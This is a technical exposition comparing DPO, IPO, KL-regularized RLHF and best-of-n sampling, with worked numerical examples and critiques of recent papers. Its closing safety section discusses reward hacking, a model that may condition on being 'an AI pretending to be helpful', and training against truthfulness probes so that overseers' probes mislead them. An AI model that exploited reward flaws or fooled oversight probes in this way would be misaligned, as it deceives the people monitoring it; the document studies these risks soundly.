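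Annotators rarely all agree about real answers, but preference data often make them look unanimous. If annotators prefer B to A 80% of the time, three independent comparisons will all favour B with probability 0.51. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, a 2024 paper, notes that datasets commonly hold only one judgment per pair, so every recorded preference appears certain. A language model shares its weights across pairs, so conflicting judgments about similar pairs can keep it from treating each preference as certain. How much they do this depends on how well the model can memorize individual examples.

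Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed the effect in small simulations. In one, each pair of three responses was compared once, with consistent results. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave all the probability to the winner at every β they tried. Another simulation had 1,000 responses, a uniform reference model and annotators who were indifferent between all the responses, so the correct policy was also uniform. They drew 1,000 comparisons at random, and by chance some responses won every comparison they appeared in while others lost every one. DPO concentrated probability on a few of these winners and lowered the losers' probabilities to as little as e⁻⁵⁷, and increasing β had only a weak effect.

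These results apply to long training runs. A gap of 5 requires the odds to change by a factor of e⁵⁰ at β = 0.1, but only by a factor of e⁰·⁵, or about 1.65, at β = 10. A short run with a large β may therefore stay close to the reference model even though the optimum is at infinity. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a remedy, but want a loss whose optimum is sensible without it.

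### IPO and the protection from a reward model

Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the log-odds of winning in DPO's objective with the win rate. The policy is trained to maximize its probability of beating a response drawn from the data distribution, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Because a win rate can't exceed 1, the KL penalty always limits how far the policy moves from the reference model.

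The optimum is again a tilted distribution, with the win rate as the reward. To train towards it, let h be the log-odds of the preferred response against the other under the policy, minus the same log-odds under the reference model. The IPO loss for one comparison is

(h − 1/(2β))².

DPO's loss keeps falling as h increases, whereas IPO's loss rises as h moves away from 1/(2β) in either direction. If there are two responses, one is always preferred and the reference model is uniform, IPO's optimum gives the preferred response a probability of σ(1/(2β)). That is 0.512 for β = 10, 0.622 for β = 1 and 0.993 for β = 0.1, so β again controls how far the optimum is from the reference model. In the simulation with 1,000 responses, a large β brought IPO close to the uniform policy.

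The drawback is that IPO gives up the shared target. In the three-response example with β = 1, and with pairs drawn from the reference model, the win rates of A, B and C are 0.423, 0.650 and 0.824. Tilting the reference model by these win rates gives probabilities of 0.643, 0.288 and 0.069, which are much closer to the reference model's than DPO's 0.400, 0.389 and 0.211. A reinforcement learning run would match IPO only if it used the win rate as its reward. IPO's loss, like DPO's, does not depend on the probabilities of responses that are missing from the data, as *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows.

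Reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model suffers less in practice from pairs in which one response is always preferred. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this is because the reward model underfits. The best reward gap for such a pair is infinite, but developers regularize the reward model, so it returns a finite gap. Reinforcement learning then applies the KL penalty to this finite reward, a second stage that DPO lacks, and β regains its effect. If the gap is 3, reinforcement learning aims to multiply the odds of the preferred response by 20 with β = 1 and by 1.35 with β = 10.

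This explanation is convincing, but it means the protection depends on how developers train the reward model. A reward model trained to the limit on the same one-sided comparisons would have the same infinite gap. Conversely, a DPO run that stopped when the implicit reward gap reached 3 would give that pair the odds that are optimal under reinforcement learning. The difference comes from when training stops and how it is regularized, which the result about optima does not cover.

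### Reference models that disfavour preferred answers

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, raise a different objection. (The Yang behind the earlier lemma on near-optimal policies is someone else.) For a preferred answer and its rival, the earlier rule for odds under the tilted distribution reads, in logarithms,

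log-odds under π* = log-odds under π_ref + reward gap/β.

If the reference model gives the preferred answer a low enough probability relative to the other answer, the sum is negative, and even the KL-regularized optimum gives the other answer more probability. The paper's main theorem states that DPO and reinforcement learning have equivalent objectives if and only if this does not happen for any pair in the data.

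A numerical case is enough to test the theorem. Suppose the reference log-odds are −5, the reward gap is 2 and β = 1, which violates the condition. The optimum of reinforcement learning then has log-odds of −5 + 2 = −3. For DPO, the Bradley–Terry model gives the preferred answer a win rate of σ(2) = 0.881. With unlimited data, the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap equals the log-odds of that win rate, which are 2. Because β = 1, the implicit reward gap is the change in log-odds from the reference model, so DPO's optimum also has log-odds of −5 + 2 = −3.

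Both methods have the same optimum, and it ranks the dispreferred answer higher. If these are the only two answers, both methods raise the preferred one from 0.7% to 4.7%, so the answer that annotators reject 88% of the time still makes up 95% of the output. The three-response example violates the condition in all three pairs, since annotators rank C above B above A and the RL optimum ranks A above B above C, but DPO's optimum still matched the RL optimum.

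In an appendix, Yang and colleagues concede that the algebra behind DPO holds regardless of the sign of the log-odds. They attribute the divergence to the loss, which they say always falls as the log-odds rise, so that DPO's optimum is at infinity rather than −3. This is true for a single comparison, or for a pair of answers on which annotators always agree. In the numerical case, however, the other answer wins 12% of comparisons. Those comparisons add a term that rises with the log-odds, and the total loss is lowest at −3.

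If annotators always agreed, the Bradley–Terry reward gap would also be infinite, and no finite reference log-odds could violate the condition. One-sided data do drive the DPO policy's log-odds to infinity, but this happens even when the reference log-odds are +5, so the cause is the annotators' unanimity and not a poor reference model. The theorem therefore fails as a statement about optima with unlimited Bradley–Terry data.

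Their point about relative advantage is correct and matters in practice. DPO's loss depends on how the policy has changed the odds between two answers, and doesn't directly measure which answer is now more probable. Wills and colleagues also note that a policy can move every pair in the preferred direction and still give the worse answer a higher probability, and that both answers in a pair can lose probability while their ratio improves. A falling DPO loss is therefore poor evidence that the model will usually give the answers people prefer. Improvement in the penalized reinforcement learning objective is poor evidence too, because the KL penalty pulls the policy toward the reference model in both methods.

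Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO's gradients become too weak to correct a bad reference model. The gradient weights each comparison by σ(−g), where g is the implicit reward gap. This weight starts at ½ for every pair, however poor the reference model, and shrinks as the policy improves on it. If the preferred answer starts with log-odds of −5, the weight falls to 0.007 by the time the two answers are equally likely with β = 1, but only to 0.38 with β = 0.1. Training on one-sided data can therefore stall well before the preferred answer becomes the more likely one, particularly if β is large or the reference log-odds are very negative. The shrinking weight affects the speed of training but doesn't change the optimum.

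In the paper's experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model and β = 0.1, 45.5% of the pairs in a popular preference dataset violated the condition. The reference log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the reward term added only 0.20 on average. Large log-odds are expected for whole responses, since log-probabilities add up over every token and longer answers tend to have lower totals. But the reward term looks too small. At β = 0.1 it corresponds to a reward gap of 0.02, which under Bradley–Terry would mean that the better answer wins only 50.5% of the time, so the scores were probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale. Because the reward term is so small relative to the log-odds, the 45.5% is roughly the share of pairs in which the reference model gives the preferred response less probability than the other one.

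The proposed remedy, constrained preference optimization, subtracts a margin from the implicit reward gap inside the loss, so that training keeps widening the gap until the preferred answer is more probable than the rejected one. In the experiments, reference models were deliberately damaged by training them on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, and DPO and the new method were then run on the remaining data. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers against a baseline, DPO's win rates after correction for length were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, compared with 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% for the new method.

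These large gains suggest that a developer with a poor reference model should want a target other than the tilted distribution. The experiments included no reinforcement learning run, so they can't show that DPO and reinforcement learning diverge.

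## The best-of-n distribution and its distance from the optimum

Best-of-n selects the response with the highest reward, regardless of how much higher it is. Its distribution therefore depends on how each response ranks among the reference model's responses, and generally differs from the tilted distribution.

### The distribution of the winning response

Let F(y) be the probability that a response drawn from the reference model has a reward no higher than r(y), and let F⁻(y) be the probability that its reward is strictly lower. The winner's reward is at most r(y) only if all n draws have rewards of at most r(y), which happens with probability F(y)ⁿ. The winner's reward is below r(y) with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. If no two responses have the same reward, the difference is the probability that y wins:

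π_n(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

Beirami and colleagues prove this for any finite set of responses with distinct rewards. If some responses have equal rewards and best-of-n sampling breaks ties at random, those responses keep their relative probabilities from the reference model, as they do under a tilted distribution.

In the three-response example, F is 0.70 for A, 0.95 for B and 1 for C. With n = 3, best-of-n returns A with probability 0.70³ = 0.343, B with probability 0.95³ − 0.70³ = 0.514, and C with probability 1 − 0.95³ = 0.143.

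A language model has so many possible responses that each one usually has a tiny probability, and it is then convenient to treat the reward as continuous. The difference between the two powers becomes a derivative, and the density of the winner is

π_n(y) = n F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ π_ref(y).

With n = 10, best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at the median reward by 0.02. The factor is 3.9 for a response at the 90th percentile and 10 for the very best responses. Gui and colleagues use this continuous form and consider it a mild simplification.

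### Best-of-n as a tilted distribution

The factor F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ equals exp((n − 1) log F(y)), so with continuous rewards, best-of-n is exactly the tilted distribution for the reward log F, with 1/β = n − 1. It is the optimal policy for a KL-regularized reinforcement learning problem that uses log F instead of the developer's reward.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, also give the version for a finite set of responses. Factoring the difference of powers shows that the transformed reward is

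log F(y) + [1/(n − 1)] log[1 + F⁻(y)/F(y) + … + (F⁻(y)/F(y))ⁿ⁻¹].

The second term lies between 0 and (log n)/(n − 1). It has no effect when rewards are continuous, because it is then the same for every response. But with only three responses, leaving it out changes the probabilities considerably. For n = 3, tilting by log F alone would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.554, 0.365 and 0.081, instead of the true 0.343, 0.514 and 0.143.

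With β = ½, the full transformed rewards of A, B and C are −0.357, 0.361 and 0.524. Tilting by these rewards at β = ½ gives exactly the best-of-3 distribution. Tilting by the original rewards at β = 1 multiplies both the odds of B against A and the odds of C against B by 2.7. Best-of-3 multiplies the first by 4.2 and the second by only 1.4, so it moves probability away from the worst response more strongly than towards the best one.

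The logarithm produces the same pattern in general. As F approaches 0, log F falls without limit, but among the top tenth of responses it varies by only about 0.1. Sessa and colleagues conclude that best-of-n mainly avoids bad responses. They also conjecture that best-of-n is more robust to reward hacking because it relies on ranks.

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards, so doubling every reward changes the tilted distribution but not the best-of-n distribution. Working out how close the two distributions are therefore requires the actual reward values.

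### How close best-of-3 comes

In the running example, best-of-3 is a reasonable match for the tilted distribution with β = 1.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference | Objective value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.350 | 0 | 0.350 |
| Best-of-3 | 0.343 | 0.514 | 0.143 | 0.800 | 0.276 | 0.524 |
| Tilted distribution | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.811 | 0.252 | 0.559 |

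Best-of-3 earns slightly less reward than the optimum and moves slightly further from the reference model. It achieves 83% of the optimum's gain in objective value. The shortfall is 0.035, which is also the KL divergence of best-of-3 from the tilted distribution, since β is 1. Users see a larger difference than these averages suggest, because best-of-3 gives them B 51% of the time rather than 39%, and C 14% of the time rather than 21%.

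A fairer comparison holds the KL divergence fixed. The next table shows the average reward of best-of-n beside the highest average reward any policy can reach at the same divergence.

| n | Average reward | Highest possible reward at the same KL | KL from reference | log n − (n − 1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.608 | 0.625 | 0.097 | 0.193 |
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.835 | 0.276 | 0.432 |
| 5 | 1.058 | 1.117 | 0.638 | 0.809 |
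| 10 | 1.373 | 1.438 | 1.216 | 1.403 |
| 50 | 1.923 | 1.924 | 2.601 | 2.932 |

The shortfall is 0.065 at n = 10 and almost disappears by n = 50, where both policies answer C more than 92% of the time. The last column gives the value of a formula that researchers have often used in place of the true KL divergence. In this example, that value is always too high.

### The formula for the KL divergence

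The formula is exact for continuous rewards. If a response comes from the reference model, its value of F is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the winner of n draws, F has density n uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log F is −1/n. The log-ratio between the two policies is log n + (n − 1) log F, so its average over winning responses is

KL(π_n ‖ π_ref) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 0.193 nats for n = 2, 1.40 for n = 10 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. The divergence grows only logarithmically with computation, which is proportional to n.

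Several well-known papers applied the formula to language models as if it were exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that for a finite set of responses it is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. One way to see this is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, one per response, in order of increasing reward, with each interval's length equal to the response's reference probability. Drawing a response is the same as drawing a uniform random number and finding its interval, and best-of-n keeps the largest of n such numbers. The formula gives the exact divergence between the distribution of that largest number and the uniform distribution. Recording only the number's interval discards information, which cannot increase a KL divergence.

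Their counterexample is the two-output model, where the divergence cannot exceed log 2 = 0.693 nats. Best-of-n gives the worse output with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the divergence soon approaches that limit. At n = 10 the true value is 0.685, but the formula gives 1.403. The formula's value grows without bound as n increases, although the policy hardly changes.

The error depends on how often the same response appears twice among the n draws. Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws from the reference model give the same response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 100 is at most 0.02 nats. The formula fails when the best response is fairly likely under the reference model. If that probability is ε, the error grows roughly as log(nε) once n is much larger than 1/ε.

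Long, open-ended answers are usually in the first situation and short factual ones in the second. In a test with the model Gemma 9B IT, the formula's value was clearly too high at n = 20 for the prompt "What is the capital of France?" The reward was the response's own log-probability under the reference model, so the best response was also the most likely one, which tends to make the error large. For such cases, the paper proposes an estimate based on the reference probability of the response that best-of-n returns. This estimate closely tracked the true divergence in the paper's examples.

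The error matters when researchers plot reward against KL divergence to compare best-of-n with trained policies. A curve drawn with the formula overstates best-of-n's distance from the reference model, so the true trade-off is at least as good as the plotted one.

### Win rate against the reference model

Best-of-n comes closest to an optimum when the goal is to win comparisons. A policy's win rate is the probability that its response has a higher reward than a separate response from the reference model. A response y wins with probability F(y), so a policy's win rate is the average of F over its responses. Gui and colleagues use this to find the highest win rate possible at each KL divergence from the reference model. The optimum is the reference model with each response y reweighted in proportion to exp(cF(y)), for some constant c.

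With continuous rewards, best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1) against the reference model. Best-of-n draws n responses and its opponent draws one, all from the reference model, and each of the n + 1 is equally likely to have the highest reward. For a finite set of responses, Beirami and colleagues show that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound on the win rate, because ties count as half a win.

The best-of-n win rate is always less than one percentage point below the optimal win rate, and the gap is largest at n = 2. Best-of-2 wins 66.7% of the time, and the best policy at the same KL divergence wins 67.6%. At n = 10 the figures are 90.91% and 90.95%.

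Beirami and colleagues also study rewind-and-repeat, which keeps drawing responses until one reaches a fixed reward threshold. It performs worse than best-of-2 at the same KL divergence, with a win rate of only 58.8%.

In the three-response example, maximizing wins differs from maximizing reward. If the higher reward always wins, A, B and C have win rates of 0.35, 0.825 and 0.975. The win rates used earlier for IPO were closer together because annotators chose partly by chance. Best-of-3 has a win rate of 68.35%, and no policy with the same KL divergence, 0.276 nats, can exceed 68.37%. The distribution tilted by the original rewards wins only 67.4% of the time at that divergence, but its average reward is 0.835, compared with 0.800 for best-of-3. Best-of-n is therefore nearly optimal for a developer who cares only about which answer is better. If the size of the improvement also matters,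 the tilted distribution can be the clearly better choice.

Even where their win rates almost match, the two policies can return poor responses at very different rates. Best-of-10 returns a response from the worst tenth of the reference model's responses only if all ten draws fall in that tenth, which happens once in ten billion answers. The policy with the optimal win rate at the same KL divergence returns one about once in 31,000 answers. The KL divergence of best-of-10 from that policy is still only 0.005 nats, because such rare events contribute almost nothing to the average.

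### When the two distributions are identical

For continuous rewards, best-of-n weights each response by exp((n − 1) log F), and the tilted distribution weights it by exp(r/β). The two distributions are the same only if (n − 1) log F equals r/β plus a constant, which means that log F must be a straight line in the reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that equality holds if and only if

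F(r) = exp((r − b)/(β(n − 1))) for r ≤ b, and F(r) = 1 above b.

If rewards follow a shifted exponential distribution, the best-of-n distribution matches the KL-regularized optimum for every n, with a different β for each n. In a shifted exponential distribution, rewards have a maximum b, most responses score a little below it, and lower scores become exponentially less likely.

With a finite number of possible responses, the match is only approximate, but the error can be very small. Balasundaram and Rameshwar consider d equally likely responses whose rewards follow the same logarithmic pattern. For n of at least 4, the KL divergence between the two policies is about n/(8(n − 2)d²). With n = 10 and d = 100, the divergence is about 0.000016 nats.

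The open reward model discussed earlier, however, gave roughly normally distributed rewards, which have no sharp maximum. For normal rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the tilted distribution raises the average reward by √(2 × KL), and standard tables list the expected reward of best-of-n.

| n | Gain from best-of-n | Highest possible gain at the same KL | KL of best-of-n from the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
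| 10 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 0.67 |

Best-of-n achieves 92% to 94% of the possible gain, which explains why it does so well on plots of reward against KL divergence. But its distribution moves further from the optimum as n grows, because the best of many samples has a fairly predictable reward, whereas rewards under the optimal tilted distribution remain as spread out as under the reference model.

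Yang and colleagues found smaller gaps in numerical experiments with randomly generated reference models and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the KL divergence between the two policies stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. The rewards in these experiments were logarithms of randomly generated probabilities. The logarithm of a uniform random number meets the condition for equality exactly, so the very small gaps may be partly due to this choice of reward.

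### The limit of long responses

The best-known theoretical link between best-of-n and KL-regularized reinforcement learning concerns very long responses. Yang and colleagues assume that a response's m tokens are drawn independently from the same distribution and that its reward is the sum of the tokens' rewards. They allow the policy a KL divergence of δ nats per token, or mδ in total, and set n = exp(mδ). As m grows, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the tilted distribution, divided by m, goes to zero.

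The token frequencies of a response determine its reward. If the frequencies of a long response have a KL divergence of d from the reference model's token distribution, the model produces such frequencies with probability roughly exp(−md). Therefore, exp(mδ) draws will include responses with divergences up to about δ, and almost none beyond that. Best-of-n picks the response with the highest reward, so its token frequencies are close to the best ones within a divergence of δ, which are those of the tilted distribution. The two policies therefore have nearly the same reward per token, and the lemma about near-optimal policies bounds the divergence between them.

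Despite this match, under these assumptions the tilted distribution draws each token independently, but best-of-n does not. In an example from Yang and colleagues with two-token responses, best-of-2 puts the most rewarding token in each position 33% of the time. If the positions were independent, both would contain it 11% of the time, but they do so only 8% of the time. One high-reward token is often enough for a response to win, so the other token is less likely to be high-reward too.

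In October 2026, Balasundaram and Rameshwar replaced the assumption of independent tokens with a Markov assumption, under which each step of the response depends only on the one before. The reward is a sum over adjacent steps. A step can include a window of earlier tokens, so the result covers any model in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The sequence must be able to get from any state to any other, must not be locked into a cycle, and must start in a state drawn from its long-run distribution. With n = exp(mδ), the divergence per token again goes to zero.

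This is a real extension, but the remaining assumptions are far from practice. A modern model's context window is often longer than its whole response, so the response never becomes long compared with the model's memory. Reward models score complete answers, and a sum of local rewards can't represent how a single wrong step can spoil a proof whose other steps are all correct.

The required number of draws is also impractically large for long responses. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token response needs about 22,000 draws, and a 500-token response needs about 5 × 10²¹. With 1,000 draws, a 500-token response is limited to about 0.014 nats per token.

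The theorems show that best-of-n and the tilted distribution are close per token, but the difference between whole responses can still grow. Suppose that each token's reward is normally distributed and δ is 0.1. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the tilted distribution is then about 0.9 nats for responses of 100 tokens and about 2.0 nats for 1,000 tokens, even though the divergence per token falls from 0.009 to 0.002. As with a single normal reward, the divergence grows because the reward of the best-of-n winner stays within a narrow range, while total reward under the tilted distribution varies more as responses get longer. The theorems therefore support the claim that the methods produce similar text on average, but they don't show that the two distributions over complete answers converge.

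### Soft best-of-n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes drawing n responses as before but choosing among them at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). As β approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. As β grows large, the choice becomes uniform, which is equivalent to sampling from the reference model. For a fixed β, the output distribution converges to the tilted distribution with the same β as n grows, without any assumption about tokens. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) give a short proof for bounded rewards in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*.

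*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also bounds the error at every n:

KL(π* ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ log(1 + V/n),

where V is the variance of exp(r/β) under the reference model divided by the square of its mean. The divergence here runs from the tilted distribution to the sampled one, the reverse of the usual order. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the running example with β = 1, V is 0.725, so the bound is 0.036 nats at n = 20 and 0.007 at n = 100.

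A stronger tilt needs far more draws, because the responses that dominate the tilted distribution may be too rare to appear among them. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 nats then takes 28 draws with β = 1 and about 550,000 with β = 0.1.

With a finite set of responses, the KL divergence eventually falls as 1/n², faster than the 1/n rate that the paper claims is the best possible in general. The paper illustrates its claim with a two-output model, but its expression for the divergence doesn't match a direct calculation. Suppose the two outputs are equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0, and β is 1. The tilted distribution gives the better output with probability 0.731. Soft best-of-2 draws the better output twice with probability 0.25. With probability 0.5 it draws one of each, and then chooses the better one with probability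 0.731, so overall it returns the better output with probability 0.616. The KL divergence is 0.030 nats, whereas the paper's expression gives 0.107. The divergence falls as 1/n² because, for large n, doubling the number of draws halves the error in each probability, and the KL divergence depends on the square of a small error. The paper's upper bound is still valid, but it overstates the divergence.

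With few draws, the soft version can still be further from its target than ordinary best-of-n. In the running example with n = 3 and β = 1, it gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.540, 0.355 and 0.105. Its average reward is 0.565, compared with 0.800 for best-of-3, and its KL divergence from the tilted distribution is 0.056 nats, compared with 0.035. Choosing at random from only three draws, most of which are A, tilts the distribution less than β = 1 should.

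Soft best-of-3 does, however, achieve nearly the highest reward possible for its small KL divergence. It is 0.062 nats from the reference model, and the maximum reward at that distance is 0.567. It effectively behaves like a tilted distribution with β = 1.85. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows the same advantage in a numerical example that also has three outputs. In that example, ordinary best-of-n stays visibly below the best trade-off between reward and divergence until n is about 50, while the soft version can stay close to it for any n.

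Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) show in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that this weakening is general. At any n, soft best-of-n is no further from the reference model in KL divergence than the tilted distribution with the same β. The proof requires only that the tilted distribution's divergence be finite, so rewards can be unbounded. The bound does not hold for ordinary best-of-n, whose divergence in the running example passes the tilted distribution's 0.252 nats at n = 3.

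Their result also lets developers check how far the sampler has moved. For each set of n draws, they subtract the entropy of the selection probabilities from log n. The difference is 0 if all the draws are equally likely to be chosen and log n if one of them is certain to be. Its average over many sets is an upper bound on the sampler's divergence from the reference model, and it never exceeds the tilted distribution's divergence by more than log 2. Phan and colleagues searched numerically for bad cases and suspect that the largest possible excess is nearer 0.15 nats.

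### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and β. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study how strongly to optimize an imperfect reward and propose Best-of-Poisson, which has only one setting, μ. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many responses, so it generates μ + 1 responses on average.

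Randomizing n turns a power into something close to an exponential. Suppose rewards under the reference model are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The winner's reward is at most x if the guaranteed draw is at most x, which has probability x, and all the additional draws are too, which has probability exp(−μ(1 − x)). Differentiating the product gives the density

(1 + μx) exp(μ(x − 1)).

The tilted distribution for a uniform reward is proportional to exp(x/β). Best-of-Poisson has the same exponential form apart from the slowly changing factor 1 + μx, and a small change in β accounts for most of that factor. When Khalaf and colleagues matched best-of-Poisson and the optimum to have the same average reward, best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the reference model was at most 0.007 nats higher. In the same comparison for ordinary best-of-n, the largest difference is 0.023 nats, at n = 3.

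The assumption of uniform rewards affects which policy best-of-Poisson approximates. Khalaf and colleagues argue that the assumption loses little generality, since a developer can replace each reward with its rank among the reference model's responses. This rank is F, so after the replacement best-of-Poisson approximates the policy with the optimal win rate, not the distribution tilted by the original reward.

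In the running example, best-of-Poisson with an average of three draws gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.384, 0.475 and 0.140. Its average reward is 0.756 at a KL divergence of 0.220 nats, and the highest possible average reward at that divergence is 0.778. It gives B too much probability and C too little because it uses only the ranking of C above B, not the size of the difference in reward. Soft best-of-n uses the reward values themselves, so it can converge to the original target with enough draws.

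## What a shared target implies about safety

If the three methods have nearly the same target distribution, it seems to follow that none is inherently more dangerous than the others.

1. How often a model misbehaves on a given prompt depends only on the probabilities it gives to its possible responses.
2. For the same reference model, reward and strength of optimization, the three methods have the same target distribution, or nearly the same.
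3. So if one method yields a model that misbehaves more often than another method's model, at least one of the two must have departed from the target.

Four explanations have been proposed for why a method might miss the shared target. With finite samples, there may be too few comparisons or draws to reach it. Optimization may stop early or settle on a different policy. Off-policy data may not include the responses that matter. There may also be approximation error, either because the network can't represent the target or because best-of-n doesn't exactly match the tilted distribution.

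The argument only compares the methods with each other, and the target they share may be unsafe. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study a reference model that predicts what a trusted person would do. They prove that a KL constraint to such a predictor does not reliably control an advanced reinforcement learning agent. This is plausible because a predictor that is uncertain about the person gives some probability p to behaviour the person would never choose, and making that behaviour certain adds only log(1/p) nats of KL divergence. If p is one in a thousand, that is 6.9 nats, and a large enough reward outweighs the penalty. Cohen and colleagues consider current systems too weak to fail in exactly this way, but their fine-tuning experiment gave some evidence that the theory is relevant in practice.

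### Who accepted the inference

Buck's claim on the Alignment Forum was narrower than step 3. Buck explicitly said that reinforcement learning and selection do not produce identical policies. But without further assumptions about how the overseer's score relates to actual usefulness, Buck argued, nobody can tell which policy will exploit the reward more at a given level of reward. Buck was replying to davidad, who had argued that changing a model's weights breaks correlations that selection preserves. Buck was also uneasy about relying on the KL penalty and wanted an argument that did not need it.

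Paul Christiano came closer to step 3 in the same thread. Sam Marks had described a model that ended up less truthful with reinforcement learning than with filtering. Christiano replied that, with a KL penalty, such a mismatch can arise only from a limit on what the model can represent, which is one of the four departures. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he considered the claim that RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is less safe than conditioning a generative model. He thought the claim was probably false for equally useful models, suspected that the differences were small, and said that experiments would be needed to settle it.

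In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues hoped to use language models as predictors because they thought a predictor would be easier to keep safe than an agent with goals. They wanted to know whether a model is still a predictor after RLHF, meaning that it has only conditioned its original distribution on some observation. They wrote that a KL penalty would be an effective way to ensure this if the Bayesian result of Korbak and colleagues holds in practice. They stressed that condition because fine-tuned models often collapse onto a few kinds of answer, which should not happen in the theoretical limit, and a model that departs from the limit in this way may depart from it in others. Even if the update is exact, the model could have conditioned on different observations that fit the same training. A model trained to score highly for helpfulness could have conditioned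 on "this is a very helpful AI" or on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful".

*Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good* argues against treating reinforcement learning and conditioning as equivalent. Conditioning here means training a model on responses labelled with human ratings, then prompting it with a high rating. The post argues that reinforcement learning seeks the highest available score even if that means exploiting the raters' biases, while a developer who uses conditioning can ask for a score that people regularly reach. The post draws this contrast only for a KL penalty smaller than the one that makes reinforcement learning a Bayesian update. At equal strength, much of the disagreement disappears, and the post also says that the policies with the very highest scores are the problem, whichever method finds them.

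### Models with identical outputs

Step 1 is nearly true by definition if misbehaviour means a bad response to a given prompt. In a long conversation, earlier responses affect later prompts, so the relevant distribution is over whole conversations, but the logic is the same.

Safety also depends on whether overseers can tell what a model is doing, and this can differ between models with identical outputs. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* described two such models. Developers train the first with a reward from probes, which are small classifiers that read the network's internal activations and estimate whether it is being truthful. They train the second only to imitate the first, until their outputs match. The commenter expected the first model to score higher on the probes for truthfulness, because its training had optimized that score directly. Anyone relying on the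 probes would then trust the first model more, even though the two behave identically.

A reward computed from activations is not a function of the response alone, so the formula for π* doesn't cover this case. The three methods still differ in how they affect probes. Best-of-n doesn't change the weights, so a probe calibrated on the reference model still reads the same network. After reinforcement learning or DPO, developers would have to check that the probe still works.

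### How much a small divergence allows

Pinsker's inequality, the √(KL/2) limit used earlier for near-optimal policies, makes "nearly the same" in step 2 precise. If two policies are 0.1 nats apart, the probability of any event differs between them by at most about 0.22. Policies can come very close to this limit. If one gives some kind of answer 61% of the time and the other gives it 39% of the time, the difference is 0.22 and the divergence can be as low as 0.098 nats.

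In the running example, best-of-3 is 0.035 nats from the tilted distribution, so the probabilities under the two can differ by at most 0.13. The largest actual difference is 0.125, for B. With normally distributed rewards and n = 100, the divergence is 0.49 nats, which allows a difference of almost 0.5.

A limit of 22 percentage points is too loose to be reassuring about rare harms. The exact limit for an event is the highest probability it can have within the allowed divergence, calculated by treating the event and its absence as the only two outcomes. The table gives this limit for a policy 0.1 nats from its target.

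| Frequency of the harm under the target | Highest frequency within 0.1 nats | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 8 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 225 times |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.2% | 12,000 times |

The error can also go the other way. A policy that never produces a harmful response can be within 0.1 nats of a target that produces one 9.5% of the time. To guarantee that a harm with a one-in-a-million probability under the target stays below one in 100,000 under the policy, the divergence must be under 0.000014 nats. None of the approximation results for best-of-n comes close to that bound for realistic rewards. For example, best-of-10 and the policy with the optimal win rate are 0.005 nats apart, but they differ by a factor of more than 300,000 in how often they return a response from the worst 10%.

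Two policies can both be close to the target in KL divergence and still have very different rates of serious misbehaviour. Step 3 remains formally correct, since any difference between the policies means at least one departs from the target, but that departure can be too small to detect by measuring KL.

### Ranks and sizes of rewards

The list of departures is also incomplete. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards, not their size, so a faulty reward can make its output distribution diverge from the tilted distribution even when both methods work perfectly.

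Suppose the reward model overrates C, the rarest response in the running example, and gives it a reward of 10 instead of 2. With β = 1, the tilted distribution gives C a probability of 0.999, up from 0.211. Best-of-3 still gives it 0.143, because C was already at the top of the ranking. If C is harmful, the tilted distribution harms nearly every user and best-of-3 harms about one in seven. For a given n and β, no amount of data or training would remove this difference, though one could call it approximation error because best-of-n only approximates the tilted distribution.

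DPO has no separate reward model that could introduce this error. Its target would give C a reward of 10 only if annotators preferred C to B in all but about one of 8,100 comparisons. A separate reward model can assign a 10 to a response unlike any that the annotators judged.

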